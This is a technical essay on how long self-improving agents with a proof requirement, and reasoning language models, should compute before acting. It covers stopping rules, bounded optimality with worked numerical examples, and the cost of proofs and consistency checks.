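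The best policy therefore doesn't always include a fixed time limit. A limit may still be sensible as protection against a faulty model, since an agent that is wrong about the two possible success rates could keep thinking for much longer than it expects.

### When the benefit comes all at once

Suppose a proof is worth 1 to an agent with a proof gate, because it allows a valuable rewrite. The proof needs exactly 50 steps, and each step subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff. The gate forbids the rewrite until the proof is finished, so even 49 steps are worth nothing on their own. Under the myopic rule, the agent stops immediately, because the first step would gain 0 and lose 0.01. The rule would allow the fiftieth step, which gains 1 and loses 0.01, but the agent never reaches it. The optimal policy is to take all 50 steps, which yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the myopic rule yields 0.

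Without the gate, an agent that is certain a proof exists wouldn't need to find it. The agent already knows that the rewrite is good and can make it immediately, which saves 0.5. In Hay and colleagues' metalevel problem, every action is available from the start, and computation only helps the agent choose among them. With a proof gate, computation also determines which actions the agent may take. The reasoning behind Theorem 5 still applies and implies that the agent should never start a proof that is certain to need more than 100 steps.

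Economists have long known that a small amount of information can be worth nothing, even when a larger amount would be valuable, because the small amount often can't change which action looks best. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces this observation to a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. The 2024 paper shows that the problem disappears under a natural measure of the amount of information, if the decision-maker always gets the most useful information of a given amount. But that doesn't help much in a proof search, because the agent can't exchange the first of 50 steps for a small chance of having the whole proof.

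The same problem arises in laboratories, where one noisy experiment may tell a scientist almost nothing but ten repetitions would be informative. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) suggests calculating the value of k repetitions together and choosing the k with the highest value per experiment. In the 50-step example, the average value per step is 0 for any k below 50 and 1/50 = 0.02 for k = 50. This is twice the cost of a step, so the agent should begin.

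The myopic rule does well if the benefit is spread over many steps. Callaway and colleagues note that it is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Suppose there is an even chance that a proof exists and, if it does, each step has a 5 percent chance of completing it. The first step brings 0.025 on average and costs 0.01. Each failed step makes it less likely that a proof exists, which reduces the value of the next step. After 28 failed steps, the probability that a proof exists has fallen to 19 percent, and another step would bring slightly less than it costs. The myopic rule stops there, and so does the optimal policy, because the value of a step can only fall further.

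Doubt about whether a proof exists has a different effect if the proof needs all 50 steps. Suppose the chance is 40 percent and the agent can't find out before step 50. Searching brings an average gain of 0.4 but uses up 0.5, so the agent shouldn't start. But if it has already taken 30 steps, the remaining 20 use up only 0.2, so it should finish. The decision depends on how much work remains, which is usually what an agent knows least about.

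### What a search reveals before it ends

Horvitz and Klein applied the value of computation to theorem proving. Their program tested whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises by looking for a counterexample, which is a way of making the premises true and the conclusion false. If the program finds a counterexample, the conclusion doesn't follow. It has a proof only after it has searched the whole space without finding one.

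But the agent learns something along the way, because the longer the program searches without finding a counterexample, the less likely it is that there is one. Horvitz and Klein ran the program on 750 random problems, and the conclusion followed in 30 percent of them. In the rest, the program had found a counterexample in about 80 percent of cases by the time it had covered 40 percent of the space. If it has found none by then, the probability that the conclusion follows has risen from 0.30 to

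0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.68.

With a heuristic that puts the search in a better order, the probability rises to 0.84 instead, because counterexamples turn up earlier.

An agent that is free to act on probabilities can benefit from an unfinished search. For example, if it should make a rewrite whenever the probability that the rewrite helps is above 0.6, the first 40 percent of the search may be enough. For an agent with a proof gate, a probability of 0.68 is no more useful than 0.30, because the agent can't make the rewrite without a proof.

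Horvitz and Klein also warn that a single-step analysis can miss the value of a longer search, and they give a formula for the value of searching many more branches at once. Using the formula requires knowing what fraction of the search space the program has covered. This is possible in propositional logic, where the space is finite and the program can calculate its size. In first-order logic, which can express general statements about numbers and programs, the space can keep growing during the search. They think it may be possible to estimate the fraction there, but leave this to future research.

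### How the blinkered rule looks further ahead

The myopic rule has remained popular because the alternatives take a lot of computation. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that an exact analysis has to consider every possible sequence of observations. Ten tests can be run in about 3.6 million different orders. Their approximation uses the statistical properties of large samples to estimate the value of many tests together.

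The myopic rule can also work well in practice. Russell and Wefald used it in an Othello program that soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Yet in the same paper they showed that the assumption behind the rule is "untenable in general".

Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the blinkered rule. An agent following it considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. For each action, the agent treats the best alternative as having a fixed value and works out the best plan for investigating that action alone. It then runs the first computation of the most valuable plan, or stops if no plan is worth carrying out. In the 50-step example, the agent considers all the steps toward the one rewrite together, finds that they are worth 0.5 and starts the search.

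In a test with 25 possible actions, the blinkered rule lost less utility, including the utility deducted for each simulation, than any other rule Hay and colleagues tried. The myopic rule stopped improving as that deduction shrank, because it soon reached points where no single simulation could change its choice. They also used a related method in a program that played Go on a small board. The method estimated the value of many more simulations of a single move, and saved unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64 percent of its games against the same program with a standard search method.

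The blinkered rule assumes that each computation provides information about only one action. Proofs often break this assumption because they share intermediate results, called lemmas. Suppose an agent can make only one of two rewrites, each worth 0.6, and each step of proof search subtracts 0.01 from its payoff. Proving either rewrite first requires the same 30-step lemma. Five more steps then complete the proof for a given rewrite with a probability of one half. Considered alone, either rewrite brings 0.3 on average, but the search subtracts 0.35, so an agent following the blinkered rule stops. If the agent instead tries the second rewrite whenever the first fails, it succeeds 75 percent of the time. This brings 0.45 on average and the search subtracts an average of 0.375, so searching is worthwhile.

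Callaway and colleagues developed a method that doesn't depend on this assumption. Before subtracting the penalty for computing, the true value of a computation lies between the myopic estimate and the value of perfect information, so their method learns from experience how to weight the two. They tested it on an agent that gathers evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction. The myopic estimate was accurate by itself when the penalty was 0.1 per computation, but the value of perfect information was the more useful guide when the penalty was 0.001. Across penalties at which making more than one observation was optimal, the learned rule did 20 percent better than the myopic rule on average.

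All these methods need a probability model of how the search will go, and exact solutions are usually too hard to calculate. Deciding how long to think also takes time, so the agent has to choose how much time to spend on that decision.

### When should a language model stop reasoning?

Language models that reason before answering face a similar choice. They write out a chain of thought in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time. If it stops early, a model can still give its current best answer, so a partial chain of thought is often useful in a way that a partial proof isn't.

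De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to make this trade-off. They scored each chain of thought by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer (on a logarithmic scale), minus a penalty for length, and trained the models on the chains that scored above average. These models used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than models rewarded only for correct answers, and their average accuracy was slightly higher. The score depends on knowing the correct answer, so a model can't calculate it for a new question and can only learn which kinds of question tend to benefit from longer reasoning.

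A later paper, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), reports that one model initially gained 3.2 percent in accuracy for every 500 tokens, but that reasoning beyond 12,000 tokens made its answers worse. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000.

Some stopping rules only check whether the answer has settled. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) measures how uncertain a model would be about its next token if its reasoning ended there, and stops the reasoning once this uncertainty levels off. This rule cut token use by 12 to 22 percent on two sets of mathematics problems without reducing accuracy. But an answer can be stable and wrong, and a model that is still uncertain may be close to a solution or making no progress.

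Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, addressed this by also predicting the model's later answers. Their system uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether its current answer is correct, whether its final answer would be correct, whether a correct answer will appear at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A simple rule then weighs these estimates against the tokens that further thinking would use. On five sets of mathematics problems, the system saved 41 percent of tokens with one model and 51 percent with another, without losing accuracy. Predicting later correct answers improved the stopping decisions, which makes sense because the myopic rule lacks this information.

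The main benefit of stopping early seems to be using fewer tokens. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) calculated that a perfect rule, which knew the correct answers and stopped each chain of thought at the best moment, would save 39 percent of tokens but raise accuracy by only about two percentage points. None of the practical rules in the study raised accuracy while using fewer tokens.

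Deadlines make the value of reasoning harder to measure. *Late but Valuable* (2026) studies simulated laboratory decisions in which the agent takes a fallback action if its answer is late. It compares two estimates of the value of extra reasoning. One multiplies the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers, and the other pairs each answer's value with its own arrival time. The two estimates can differ sharply. For example, if half of the answers arrive on time but the best ones take longest, the first estimate is too high.

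Agents can also save effort by giving up on tasks they can't complete, which is closer to the problem of searching for a proof that may not exist. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ends a task as soon as the model predicts that it is infeasible. Depending on the model, this saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed attempts and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on how much a success is worth. If it is worth the tokens used in 100 typical failed attempts, losing even 1.6 percentage points outweighs the most the rule can save.

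## Why judge the whole program instead of each decision to think?

Deciding how long to think also takes time, so an agent that tries to get every such decision right faces an infinite regress. Comparing whole programs avoids this because a program's overall results already reflect all the time it spends thinking, including the time spent deciding how long to think. The best program often runs a quick procedure first and then a slower, better one if there is time. The slower procedure can be a proof search, but sometimes the best program doesn't include one.

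### The regress

An agent can estimate the value of another minute of proof search, but the estimate itself takes time, say ten seconds. The agent could first work out whether the estimate is worth those ten seconds, but that also takes time, and so on without end.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that expected utility theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains why economists had trouble doing so. They had begun to model imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, after allowing for its costs. But if people can't work out the best action, it seems inconsistent to assume that they can work out the best procedure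 for choosing one.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount. A fuller description includes choosing a method for setting the amount, a still fuller one includes choosing how to pick that method, and there is no obvious place to stop. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem.

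In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) argues that an infinite regress is harmless if, from some level on, going up another level no longer changes the decision. Mongin's example of a harmful regress simplifies a model from *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988). A firm chooses how much to produce at each wage, and it pays programmers that same wage to calculate the answer. At the second level, the firm looks for the best production rule after subtracting the cost of the programmers. Finding that rule also takes programming, but only the third level includes this cost.

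Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it can produce more different decisions. At any given wage, the cheapest rule that gives the right output is one that always gives that output. But the firm needs a different constant rule for each wage, so picking the right one requires a rule that varies with the wage. That rule is expensive, so the next level replaces it in turn. The regress never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage. Mongin concludes that optimizing can be irrational here, though the result depends on the same wage affecting the costs at every level.

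### Answers from economics and philosophy

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited time should often "satisfice", which means taking the first option that is good enough. Thorstad's example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested ending the regress in the same way, by having the agent stop deliberating at some level and make a satisfactory choice.

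Thorstad objects that satisficing also requires decisions. The traveller has to choose the price limit, the order in which to look at hotels and when to lower her standards, and she could deliberate about each. The same is true of an agent that searches for a proof until it has searched "long enough", because something has to determine how long that is.

Lipman answers that economists can build a consistent model that includes every level. Suppose a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing otherwise. He knows the rule but not which option pays more. He can guess, do the calculation or look for a better algorithm, and he may be unsure how well any of these would work. Lipman adds such options to the model level by level and proves that the process eventually reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available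 way of thinking about those options. An ordinary infinite sequence of levels may not be enough, so the proof uses a longer, "transfinite" one.

These levels are steps in building the model. The person in it picks the option that seems best to him, without working through them. Lipman's result therefore removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't give an agent's designer a way to calculate how long a search should last. Thorstad also doubts that a problem with so many levels still resembles the one a limited agent faces.

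Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately. If the traveller's quick search was a sensible use of her time but led her to a poor hotel, her search was rational even though her booking was not. This lets us say that a good method had a bad result, but a designer still has to choose a method.

### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, approached the problem from the designer's side. They distinguished four standards for an agent:

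- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. No real agent can do this in a complicated environment, because working out the best action takes time.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.
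- An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best computations for each decision. But choosing them also takes time, and it is often harder than the original decision.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

They define the last of these as follows:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is a set of possible environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs program l. A program that thinks for too long and misses an opportunity has a lower V, whether it spent the time choosing an action or choosing what to compute.

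A bounded-optimal program can therefore waste time on individual decisions. Suppose a minute of search helps with half of an agent's decisions and is useless for the other half. A 40-second check would show which half a decision belongs to but save only 30 seconds of search on average. If time is all that matters, the better program skips the check and searches for a minute every time, even though half of those searches are useless.

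Some program always meets the definition, because a machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess. The number of programs it could hold has about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results when losses on time are counted, but nobody knows which one.

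The definition doesn't include a method for finding the best program. If an engineer finds it in advance, the agent loses no time searching. A self-improving agent does some of the searching while it runs, so we have to judge its initial program together with its search for better ones. The Gödel machine in the earlier example made a "globally optimal" rewrite but would have earned more without its proof searcher. If the environment in that example was the only possible one, the machine's program was not bounded-optimal.

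### Three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian calculated the best program for a simple kind of agent. The program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, which is the average reward from following its recommendation. When the agent has to act, it follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed. The environment resets after each decision.

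Suppose there are three procedures: A takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7.

With a fixed deadline, the agent knows when it must act and gains nothing by acting earlier. By Theorem 1, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is at 6 seconds, that procedure is B. Running A first would be pointless, because the agent already knows B will finish.

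Suppose each second subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running. By Theorem 2, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value of q − ct. If c is 0.05, A yields 0.1, B yields 0.25 and C yields 0.35, so the agent should run C.

With a stochastic deadline, the agent knows only how likely the deadline is to come at each moment. A signal announces it, and the agent then acts immediately. It may now be worth running several procedures, because the early ones provide an answer in case the deadline comes soon. The value of a sequence s is

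V(s) = Σᵢ [P(Tᵢ₊₁) − P(Tᵢ)] Qᵢ

where Tᵢ is the time at which the i-th procedure finishes, P(t) is the probability that the deadline comes by time t, and Qᵢ is the highest quality among the first i procedures. The bracket is the probability that the deadline comes after procedure i finishes and before the next one does. For the last procedure, P(Tᵢ₊₁) is set to 1.

If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the sequence A, B, C finishes its procedures at 2, 7 and 14 seconds. Its value is

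(0.7 − 0.2) × 0.2 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × 0.7 = 0.25

C adds nothing because it would finish after the latest possible deadline. Running B alone is also worth 0.25. Starting with A gives the agent an answer three seconds earlier but delays B by two seconds, and here the two effects cancel out.

A program's performance profile gives the quality of its answer if it has to act at time t. For the sequence A, B, C, the profile is 0 until 2 seconds, 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds, and 0.5 from 7 to 14 seconds. When the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in an interval, the program's value is the average of its profile over that interval.

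Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best sequence whose procedures go from lower to higher quality and from shorter to longer running time. Adding a better procedure at the end never makes a sequence worse, because the agent still has its earlier answer if the deadline comes first. An algorithm can find the best sequence in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. The designer can run this algorithm before the agent starts, so it uses none of the agent's time.

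### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the approach in a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to the right bins. To avoid a jam, the machine rejects any letter it hasn't read by the time the next one arrives. It could choose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Slower networks were more accurate. A network that ran for t seconds had an assumed accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), or about 59 percent for one second and 99 percent for five.

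They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network, and with two simple rules that picked a network likely to finish in 50 or 90 percent of cases. Both the sequence and the single network performed best at about six letters per minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7 percent better on the same hardware. Starting with a fast network gives the machine a reading to use if the next letter comes early, so it rejects fewer letters.

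The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable, while its own performance hardly changed. Russell and Subramanian concluded that an agent with limited computing power should have a range of default behaviours, from quick and crude to slow and sophisticated. The assumed accuracy curve affects the size of the gain but not the reason for putting quick procedures first.

### One program for every deadline

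It is probably very hard to find the exact best program for a more complicated agent. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. Once environments are complex enough, l running on kM does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on M. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in a similar way when they compare algorithms. The property is useful only if k is fairly small, and a k as large as the hidden constants Schmidhuber criticised would make it worthless in practice.

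One program can have this property for many deadlines at once. Russell and Subramanian's universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the procedures above, it runs nothing, then A, then A again, then C.

A machine four times faster is enough. Suppose the best program for some deadline needs 5 seconds. The universal program matches it once it has finished the 8-second stage. The stages up to that point take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, and the faster machine can do 20 seconds' worth of work in 5. This holds for any deadline, because the doubling limits always add up to less than four times the time the best program needs.

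Without the faster machine, the universal program can do much worse. It finishes A after 2 seconds and C after 11. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds, C always finishes too late, and the program's value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can stop when the signal arrives. If each second carries a fixed penalty, the designer has to set a quality level at which the program stops. This is much like Simon's satisficing, except that the designer sets the level by calculating what the best program would achieve under that penalty.

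### Where a proof search belongs

An agent that requires proofs runs one of many programs its machine could run. Whether that program is the best one depends on the time available and the alternatives.

A hypothetical delivery robot can change its control program only before it sets off, and it restores the original program after each trip. The original program earns an average of 0.5 per trip. The robot can spend 10 minutes testing possible rewrites, which raises the average to 0.8, or 60 minutes searching for a proof, which raises the average to 1.0, including trips where it finds no proof.

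If the robot knows it has to leave in 30 minutes, it should only run the tests. If it has 90 minutes, it should only search for a proof. If each minute of delay lowers the payoff by 0.001, the proof search yields 0.94 and the tests yield 0.79. At 0.01 per minute, the proof search yields 0.40, which is less than the 0.50 from leaving at once, while the tests yield 0.70.

Now suppose a call tells the robot when to leave, and the call is equally likely to come at any time within a certain period. The table gives each program's average reward. In each of them, the robot uses its original program if nothing better is ready.

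| Program | Call within 100 minutes | Call within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No tests or proof search | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tests only | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Proof search only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Tests, then proof search | 0.83 | 0.75 |

If the call comes within 100 minutes, the best program runs the tests first and the proof search last. If it comes within 60 minutes, the proof search never finishes in time, so the designer can leave it out. A robot with a proof gate can't act on the test results, so it earns at most 0.70 with the 100-minute limit and 0.50 with the 60-minute limit.

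The proof gate can also be part of the best program. If testing took 50 minutes instead of 10, the robot wouldn't have time for both testing and the proof search, and in the 100-minute case the best program would go straight to the search. The same would be true if the tests took 10 minutes but acting on their results carried a 3 percent chance of an accident that reduced the reward by 10 units. The average reward after testing would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5, no better than the original program's.

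Putting the proof search last loses nothing in this example, because the robot would otherwise be waiting for the call. For a Gödel machine that gives half of its processor to the search while it is earning rewards, the search is closer to a fixed loss of time.

The robot also restores its original program after each trip, so a bad rewrite affects only one trip. If rewrites were permanent, a bad one could also affect later trips and later choices of rewrite. The definition of bounded optimality would still apply, because it counts everything that happens to the agent. But Russell and Subramanian's theorems about the best sequence assume that the environment resets, so they would not apply.

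The designer also needs to know the quality and running time of each procedure. Russell and Subramanian showed that an agent can learn the procedures and their qualities from experience and still build a program close to the optimum. For example, if the learned procedures are within 0.02 of the best ones and the quality estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, the program is within 0.04 of the optimum. They left learning the running times to future work, and the running time of a proof search is particularly hard to predict.

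### Deadlines without warning

Russell and Subramanian also left open the case in which no signal announces the deadline, which they compare to walking blindfolded towards a cliff. For example, a researcher who keeps improving a paper risks a rival publishing first. The agent can no longer wait for the deadline and then give its best answer so far. It has to choose when to stop, and if it waits too long it gets nothing.

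Suppose the robot's customer may cancel without warning at any time in the next 100 minutes, with every moment equally likely, and the robot earns nothing if it hasn't left by then. Leaving immediately is worth 0.5. Leaving after the tests is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the robot runs the tests and then waits for the proof search to finish, it leaves after 70 minutes and earns 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 on average. Skipping the tests raises this to 0.40, which is still worse than leaving immediately. A robot with a proof gate should therefore set off with its original program without searching for a proof.

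## How expensive are the proofs?

The time needed to find a proof depends on how long the shortest proof is and how well the agent can guess where to look. The time to search every possible proof grows exponentially with proof length, and some true statements have only enormous proofs. AI systems have recently cut the time needed for many proofs from years of expert work to weeks, days or hours. But those proofs are about mathematics or the behaviour of code, and a Gödel machine usually has to prove something about the outside world too.

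### Length and search

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) estimates how many steps it takes to check a proof and to find one by brute force. Checking a proof of l bits takes on the order of l² steps, because a program has to compare each line with the axioms and the earlier lines. There are almost 2ˡ⁺¹ strings of up to l bits, so checking them all takes about 2ˡ⁺¹ × l² steps.

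A 100-bit proof is about as long as a 12-letter word. Checking it takes roughly 10,000 steps. Finding it by brute force could take 2.5 × 10³⁴ steps, or 800 million years on a machine that does a billion billion steps per second. Each extra bit roughly doubles the time.

A Gödel machine's bias-optimal search can do much better when a short program can write a long proof, such as a proof that repeats the same argument for a million cases. But even a searcher that always guessed right would have to write the proof down, which is impossible if the shortest proof is too long.

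### True statements with only long proofs

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) describes how to construct such statements by adapting Gödel's argument. For a consistent formal system T with enough arithmetic, the statement is "this statement has no proof in T of length n or less". If it had such a proof, it would be false, and checking the proof within T would refute it, so T would be inconsistent. The statement is therefore true, and its proofs in T are all longer than n. It can still be proved in T by checking that no string of length n or less is a proof of it. If n is a trillion, the statement is short, but every proof of it in T has more than a trillion symbols.

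A stronger system can prove the same statement quickly. If we add the axiom "T is consistent", the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a short proof. In 1936, Gödel announced a general result of this kind, now called the speed-up theorem. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statements have a proof of length k in the stronger system but no proof shorter than f(k) in the weaker one.

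An agent with an excellent search may therefore still fail to find a proof because its axioms are too weak. Schmidhuber suggests adding useful theorems as axioms, but this helps less than one might expect from the speed-up theorem. If T can already prove a theorem, adding it as an axiom shortens other proofs by at most the length of that theorem's own proof. The enormous reductions in proof length come from axioms that T can't prove, which the designers have to accept on other grounds.

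### The cost of checking a reasoner

A contradictory formal system can prove any statement, including that every rewrite is an improvement, so an agent would want to know that its own system, T, is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But an agent with a limited lifetime only needs to know that no proof in T of length n or less leads to a contradiction.

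T can prove this for any particular n. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the proof must be at least n^ε symbols long, for some positive ε that depends on T. Pudlák later showed that many systems, including the standard axioms of arithmetic and set theory, have a proof whose length is polynomial in n. For some systems, he narrowed the length of the shortest proof to between n/(log n)² and n, apart from constant factors. If those factors are 1, ruling out contradictions of up to a trillion symbols takes a proof of between about 600 million and a trillion symbols.

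*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses Friedman's bound to derive Gödel's theorem. If T could prove its own consistency, its consistency for proofs up to length n would follow by filling in the value of n, which takes only about log n symbols. For large n, the resulting proof would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows. An agent therefore can't prove once and for all, within its own system, that the system is consistent. Each time it extends the guarantee to cover longer proofs, it needs a longer consistency proof.

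The guarantee is also worth little if the agent doubts its system, because a contradictory system could prove its own consistency too. An agent that reasons in a trusted system S gains more by checking a stronger system T before adopting it. Pudlák conjectures that if T can prove S consistent, the length of the proof S needs to rule out contradictions in T of length up to n grows faster than any polynomial in n. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), such a result would mean that if someone trusts only a weak system, any proof they could actually read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. The agent would have to do more work to get the guarantee than to do the reasoning it covers.

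A proof of the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, so finding one is probably very difficult. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš that one can sometimes add an axiom that S can't prove and still check the resulting system for contradictions with proofs of polynomial length. The length of the proofs therefore depends on which axiom the agent adds. These results are only about contradictions, and Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty if an agent is to trust its own proofs.

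### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a new program gives the same outputs as the agent's current one.

This doesn't prevent an agent from proving things about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that adds a number to itself gives the same output as one that doubles it. The agent can also choose which rewrites to consider, so if it can't prove anything about one, it can write another that is easier to reason about. Hutter points out that for well-specified problems, people usually invent an algorithm and prove that it works, and can often prove a good limit on its running time.

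Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime will meet only finitely many. A computer can always find out whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps. But checking every input this way may not be practical, since there are about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits.

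### Two ways to pay for the search

Hutter's HSEARCH starts with a program that solves a problem, perhaps very slowly, and tries to get the answer for a given input x faster. It divides the processor between three tasks:

- 10 percent goes to listing all proofs in order of length. HSEARCH keeps any program that provably gives the same outputs as the original within a stated time limit.
- 10 percent goes to calculating those time limits for the input x.
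- 80 percent goes to running the program with the lowest time limit so far. HSEARCH runs it for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and picks the best available program at each restart.

HSEARCH can therefore produce an answer with the original program even if it never finds a better one. Hutter proved that its total running time is at most

5t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

for any program that provably solves the problem within time t(x). Hutter could reduce the 5 to just over 4, but no further. The constants d and c don't depend on x, but c includes the cost of finding the proof and is about 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ × l² for a proof of l bits. For a 100-bit proof, that is 10³⁶ steps, or 32 billion years on the machine described above. HSEARCH has to pay this only once if it remembers its place in the list of proofs, so the cost matters less if it solves many problems or very large ones.

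Peter van Emde Boas noticed that the formal system that HSEARCH uses can't prove HSEARCH correct, because such a proof would also prove the system consistent. If an agent had to prove in that system that a new program gives the same outputs as its old one, it couldn't adopt HSEARCH.

AIXI(t,l), which Hutter (2000) describes in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, does all its proof search before its first action. It writes out every string of length L, keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates its own future reward, and discards programs longer than l bits. Before each action, it runs each remaining program for up to t steps, then takes the action output by the program with the highest reward estimate.

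Schmidhuber puts the setup time on the order of L × 2ᴸ, but Hutter's paper gives L² × 2ᴸ. For L = 100, Hutter's formula raises the earlier figure from four million years to 400 million. After the setup, the agent is still slow because each action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps.

Suppose two agents each run for 24 hours on a machine that does 10¹⁵ steps per second. Each starts with a program that earns 1 unit of reward per hour with the whole processor, and a better program would earn 2. An agent can't switch until it has a proof, and the right proof is the last one it tries. One agent searches first and acts afterwards, as AIXI(t,l) does, but we ignore the extra computation for each action. The other uses 10 percent of the processor for proofs and 80 percent for acting, as HSEARCH does. The table gives their total rewards.

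| Schedule | 50-bit proof | 55-bit proof |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, then act | 44.9 | 0 |
| Search and act together | 25.9 | 19.2 |
| Never search | 24 | 24 |

The whole processor can find the 50-bit proof in 1.6 hours, while a tenth of it needs 15.6 hours, so searching first is much better. But the 55-bit proof takes the whole processor 60 hours, and the first agent therefore never acts. The second agent loses only the 20 percent of its processor that it isn't using to act. An agent that doesn't know the proof's length can't tell which schedule is better.

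### What proofs cost in 2026

Practical theorem proving takes much less work than listing every proof. A standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about half a working day per line of code.

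Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would make proofs far cheaper to write. A model can safely make mistakes in a proof because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). They cover 239 test programs, an average of about 750,000 lines per program.

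Other projects give a better idea of the time involved:

- Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes.
- OpenAI took 17 hours to check its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, roughly estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours.
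- Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another, with verification. This took about 2 person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.
- Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, describes a proof of a recent theorem in financial mathematics. Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines in three weeks of nearly non-stop work.

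Dollar figures are harder to find. Traytel used an individual subscription, Claude Max 5x, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 at $100 a month. But the subscription price may not reflect the cost of the computing used.

These figures probably understate what an agent with a proof gate would spend. The Fermat project and Traytel's both started from proofs that mathematicians had already written, so Claude knew roughly what to look for. An agent considering a new rewrite usually has no such guide and may be looking for a proof that doesn't exist. The figures also come from successful projects, while the agent would spend time on failed searches too. If one search in ten succeeds and each takes 17 hours, the agent spends an average of 170 hours per rewrite. That may be reasonable for a change it will use for years, but not for one it needs within half an hour.

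### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

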